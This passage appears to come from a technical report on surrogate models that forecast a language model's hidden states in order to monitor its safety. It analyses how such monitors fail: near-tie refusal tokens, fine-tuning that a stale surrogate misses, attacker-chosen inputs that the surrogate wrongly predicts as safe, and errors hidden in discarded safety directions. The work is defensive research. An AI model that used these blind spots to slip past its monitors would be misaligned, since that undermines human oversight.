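When a surrogate forecasts beyond the next token, a small error in the hidden state can change which token comes next, and that token affects everything after it. Suppose a model is about to start its reply and the only two likely tokens are "Sorry", with a score of 2.00, and "Sure", with a score of 1.98. The gap between the scores depends on one direction of the final hidden state. If the surrogate's error along that direction lowers the gap by 0.03, "Sure" comes out ahead by 0.01.

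Such an error can be tiny. If the hidden state has length 100 and moving one unit along this direction changes the gap by 1, an error of 0.03 is 0.03% of the state's length. At that length, even if Kayal and Dashti's average error of 19% were spread evenly over all 2,048 directions, it would be about 0.42 along each.

If the software always picks the most likely token, the real model writes "Sorry" and the surrogate continues from "Sure". They then process different text, and the distance between their states can jump to the distance between a refusal and an answer. Jaca and colleagues saw sudden jumps of this kind after tiny changes to a prompt.

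When the software samples tokens at random, even a perfect copy of the model can take a different path. Here the probabilities are 50.5% for "Sorry" and 49.5% for "Sure", so two independent runs of the same model start differently about half the time. Suppose 2% of replies that start with "Sorry" turn out unsafe, and 60% of those that start with "Sure". The probability of an unsafe reply is then

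$$0.505 \times 0.02 + 0.495 \times 0.60 \approx 0.307.$$

A perfect copy of the model that generated one reply and used it as the forecast would be right 57% of the time ($0.307^2 + 0.693^2 \approx 0.574$), compared with 69% for always predicting a safe reply.

### One path or many

Forecasting the probability of an unsafe reply is much less sensitive to the near tie. The surrogate's error changes the two token probabilities to 49.75% and 50.25%, which raises its estimate of the unsafe probability from 30.7% to 31.1%. The same error changes a forecast based on the most likely first token from 2% to 60%.

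Small errors in token probabilities can still add up. For any text so far, compare the probability that the surrogate and the model give to every possible set of next tokens, and let $d$ be the largest difference. Over $n$ tokens, the surrogate's probability for any event is off by at most

$$1 - (1-d)^n.$$

To see why, suppose the surrogate and the model run with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While their texts match, they produce the same next token with probability at least $1-d$. The probability that their texts differ after $n$ tokens is therefore at most the expression above, and the event can turn out differently only if the texts differ.

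In the example, $d$ is 0.0075 at the first token. If $d$ were that large at every token, the bound would be 7% after 10 tokens, 31% after 50 and 78% after 200. Errors at different tokens may partly cancel, so the real error could be much smaller.

A surrogate can also fail by averaging over paths. Suppose the safety score is 1 after "Sure" and −1 after "Sorry", and the alarm threshold is 0.5. A linear surrogate fitted to many sampled replies predicts the average score, −0.01, which no reply has, so the alarm stays off even though almost half the replies cross the threshold.

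One remedy is to directly fit the probability of crossing the threshold. Another is to simulate many paths, giving the surrogate a newly sampled token at each step. With 100 paths, an estimate of 31% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If an unsafe outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, about 3,000 paths are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Probability forecasts need a different kind of test, since a single safe reply doesn't refute a forecast that a reply has a 31% chance of being unsafe. Researchers can sample many replies to each prompt and compare the unsafe share with the forecast, or check whether about 31% of all the replies with that forecast turn out unsafe. Carson and Reisizadeh's free-running simulation came close to such a test, but only for the overall distribution of outcomes.

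### Changes to the model

Fine-tuning can change a model's safety behaviour while barely affecting its other abilities. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its layer-19 states on successful jailbreaks resemble those on failed ones. They compared the states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few features from a large set. On 1,988 new jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by only 0.09%. A surrogate fitted before fine-tuning could keep forecasting compliance on these prompts, yet its average error on ordinary conversations might hardly increase.

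The fine-tuning method they used, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), shows how this can happen. It adds a few terms to a weight matrix, each of the form

$$\Delta W = a\,b^{\top}.$$

Such a term changes the matrix's output for an input $h$ by $a\,(b\cdot h)$, which is zero if $h$ is perpendicular to $b$. If ordinary conversations have almost no component along $b$, tests on them won't reveal the change. A jailbreak with a large component along $b$ will produce a different trajectory.

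More extensive training can change the dynamics themselves. Harrasse and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were harder to predict than their base versions, even when each model was fitted separately. A new version trained from scratch has a different coordinate system, so it needs a new reduction, dynamics rule and safety readout. Carson and Reisizadeh got weak results across model families, so there is little reason to expect the old surrogate to carry over.

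Refitting the dynamics requires only new recordings, but refitting the readout may also require new labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. A sensible precaution is to tie each surrogate to one set of weights and, after every update, repeat a fixed test that includes known jailbreaks. The test will miss changes that affect only conversations outside it. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a language model's surrogate becomes outdated as developers fine-tune the model.

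### Unusual inputs

Attackers look for inputs that a system's designers didn't expect, so the surrogate's errors during an attack may be much larger than its errors on test data. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. On the scrambled words, nearly all the activity in their analysis was reconstruction error, so they couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

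Unusual inputs can come from innocent mistakes such as typos. When Suresh and colleagues put a typo in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. A surrogate fitted to clean text would then have to predict a model whose behavior had changed.

An attacker who knows about the surrogate could search for inputs where it predicts safe behavior but the real model misbehaves. Conformal guarantees don't cover inputs chosen this way.

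The safety readout can also fail on new inputs, even if the surrogate predicts the hidden state correctly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers on eight datasets with changes such as a different language or altered names. The classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Ordinary probes aren't always reliable either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states to recognise whether a question was answerable, and the probes' performance varied widely on new kinds of data.

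### Tracking the one-step residual

As the model writes, software can compare each new state with the surrogate's prediction from the previous one. The difference is the one-step residual,

$$r_t = z_t - G(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}).$$

The residual is the surrogate's prediction error at each step. Computing it takes one small prediction and requires no labels. A series of unusually large residuals suggests that the surrogate doesn't fit the current conversation. However, each residual is available only after the real step, so it can't warn of a sudden change in advance.

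Static reconstruction errors suggest that mild shifts will be hard to detect. Suresh and colleagues scored hidden states by combining the sparse autoencoder's error with a term that rises when rarely used features are active. For a small GPT-2 trained only on stories without typos, the average score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half of the words had typos. When 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped substantially with those for clean text. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, also warns that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

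Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) altered the keys in a language model's cache in two ways, each leaving them with an average cosine similarity of 0.822 to the originals. Adding random noise to the keys in one of the model's 28 layers cut its score from 0.665 to 0.030. Replacing that layer's keys with the nearest genuine keys from other passages gave a score of 0.695.

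Errors in a direction with little variance are especially easy to miss. Suppose a surrogate has 100 ordinary coordinates with independent Gaussian residuals of variance 1, and a safety coordinate whose residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared length of the whole residual is usually about 100, give or take 14. If the safety coordinate is suddenly wrong by 1, the squared length rises by only about 1, too little to notice.

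Dividing each residual by its normal standard deviation makes the error visible, because the error then adds about 100 to the squared length, roughly seven times the normal spread. However, the division requires accurate estimates of very small variances, and it also magnifies harmless noise in other low-variance directions.

It does not help with directions that the surrogate has discarded, as in the earlier example of a surrogate that explained 99.9% of the variance but missed the safety coordinate. An operator can handle that case by applying the safety readout to the full hidden state and comparing the result with the forecast score. This comparison still misses errors in other discarded directions until they affect the score.

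Checking every token also makes false alarms more likely. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token reply has a 63% chance of at least one. Setting the threshold from the largest residual in each complete calibration conversation avoids this but makes the check less sensitive.

*OOD-RL-Bench* includes another approach, which fits several models to resampled versions of the same data and measures how much their predictions disagree. For a surrogate, this would work at every future step of a rollout, before the real states exist. But it multiplies the computation by the number of surrogates, and they can agree closely on the wrong forecast if they all discard the same safety direction.

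### Restarting, shortening and abstaining

The true hidden state becomes available after every token, so a surrogate can restart its forecast from there. Restarting removes the accumulated error, resets the earlier rollout bound to zero, and requires little more than access to the hidden states. But a warning 36 steps ahead still needs a 36-step rollout, and restarting can't correct a rule that no longer fits the model.

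Koopman autoencoders can also correct a forecast before new true states arrive. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (Fathi, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes *periodic re-encoding*, in which the surrogate converts its forecast back into a full state every few steps and encodes it again. This helps because a long linear rollout can drift to vectors that the encoder would never produce. Re-encoding at every step can also accumulate errors, so the interval needs tuning. The method improved forecasts for every simple simulated system tested except one that has an exact linear form.

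Nagdi, Nikolados and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers*, re-encode only when a statistical test detects drift. The test tracks how much re-encoding would change the next prediction. This cut the squared error after 200 steps from 0.0427 to 0.0113 for an oscillator that can switch between two wells, but unnecessary corrections raised the error from 0.0001 to about 0.004 for a smooth genetic cycle.

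Neither group tested language models. Re-encoding also doesn't compare the forecast with the real system, so it may turn a forecast on the wrong side of a refusal boundary into a more plausible state that is still on the wrong side.

A shorter horizon makes the forecast more accurate but gives less warning. With $d = 0.0075$, cutting a forecast from 50 tokens to 10 lowers the bound on its probability error from 31% to 7%. An operator could set the horizon based on recent residuals. The shorter forecast would miss harm that develops later, and it could still be wrong about the next token when the top candidates are nearly tied.

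The remaining option is to abstain, which means giving no forecast and sending the conversation to a slower monitor or a human reviewer. If a surrogate abstained on 2% of a million daily conversations, 20,000 a day would need another check. Letting those conversations continue unchecked would allow attackers to avoid monitoring by writing unusual inputs, while blocking the conversations would penalise harmless users who make many typos or write in a rare language.

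Abstention can also make test results look better than they are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and the surrogate abstains on 50, including eight of the unsafe ones. If it detects the other two, its detection rate is 100% among the conversations it scored but only 20% overall. Abstention works only when the mismatch is detected. If the surrogate discards a direction that matters for safety, an error in that direction can go unnoticed, and the surrogate can still produce a confident forecast.
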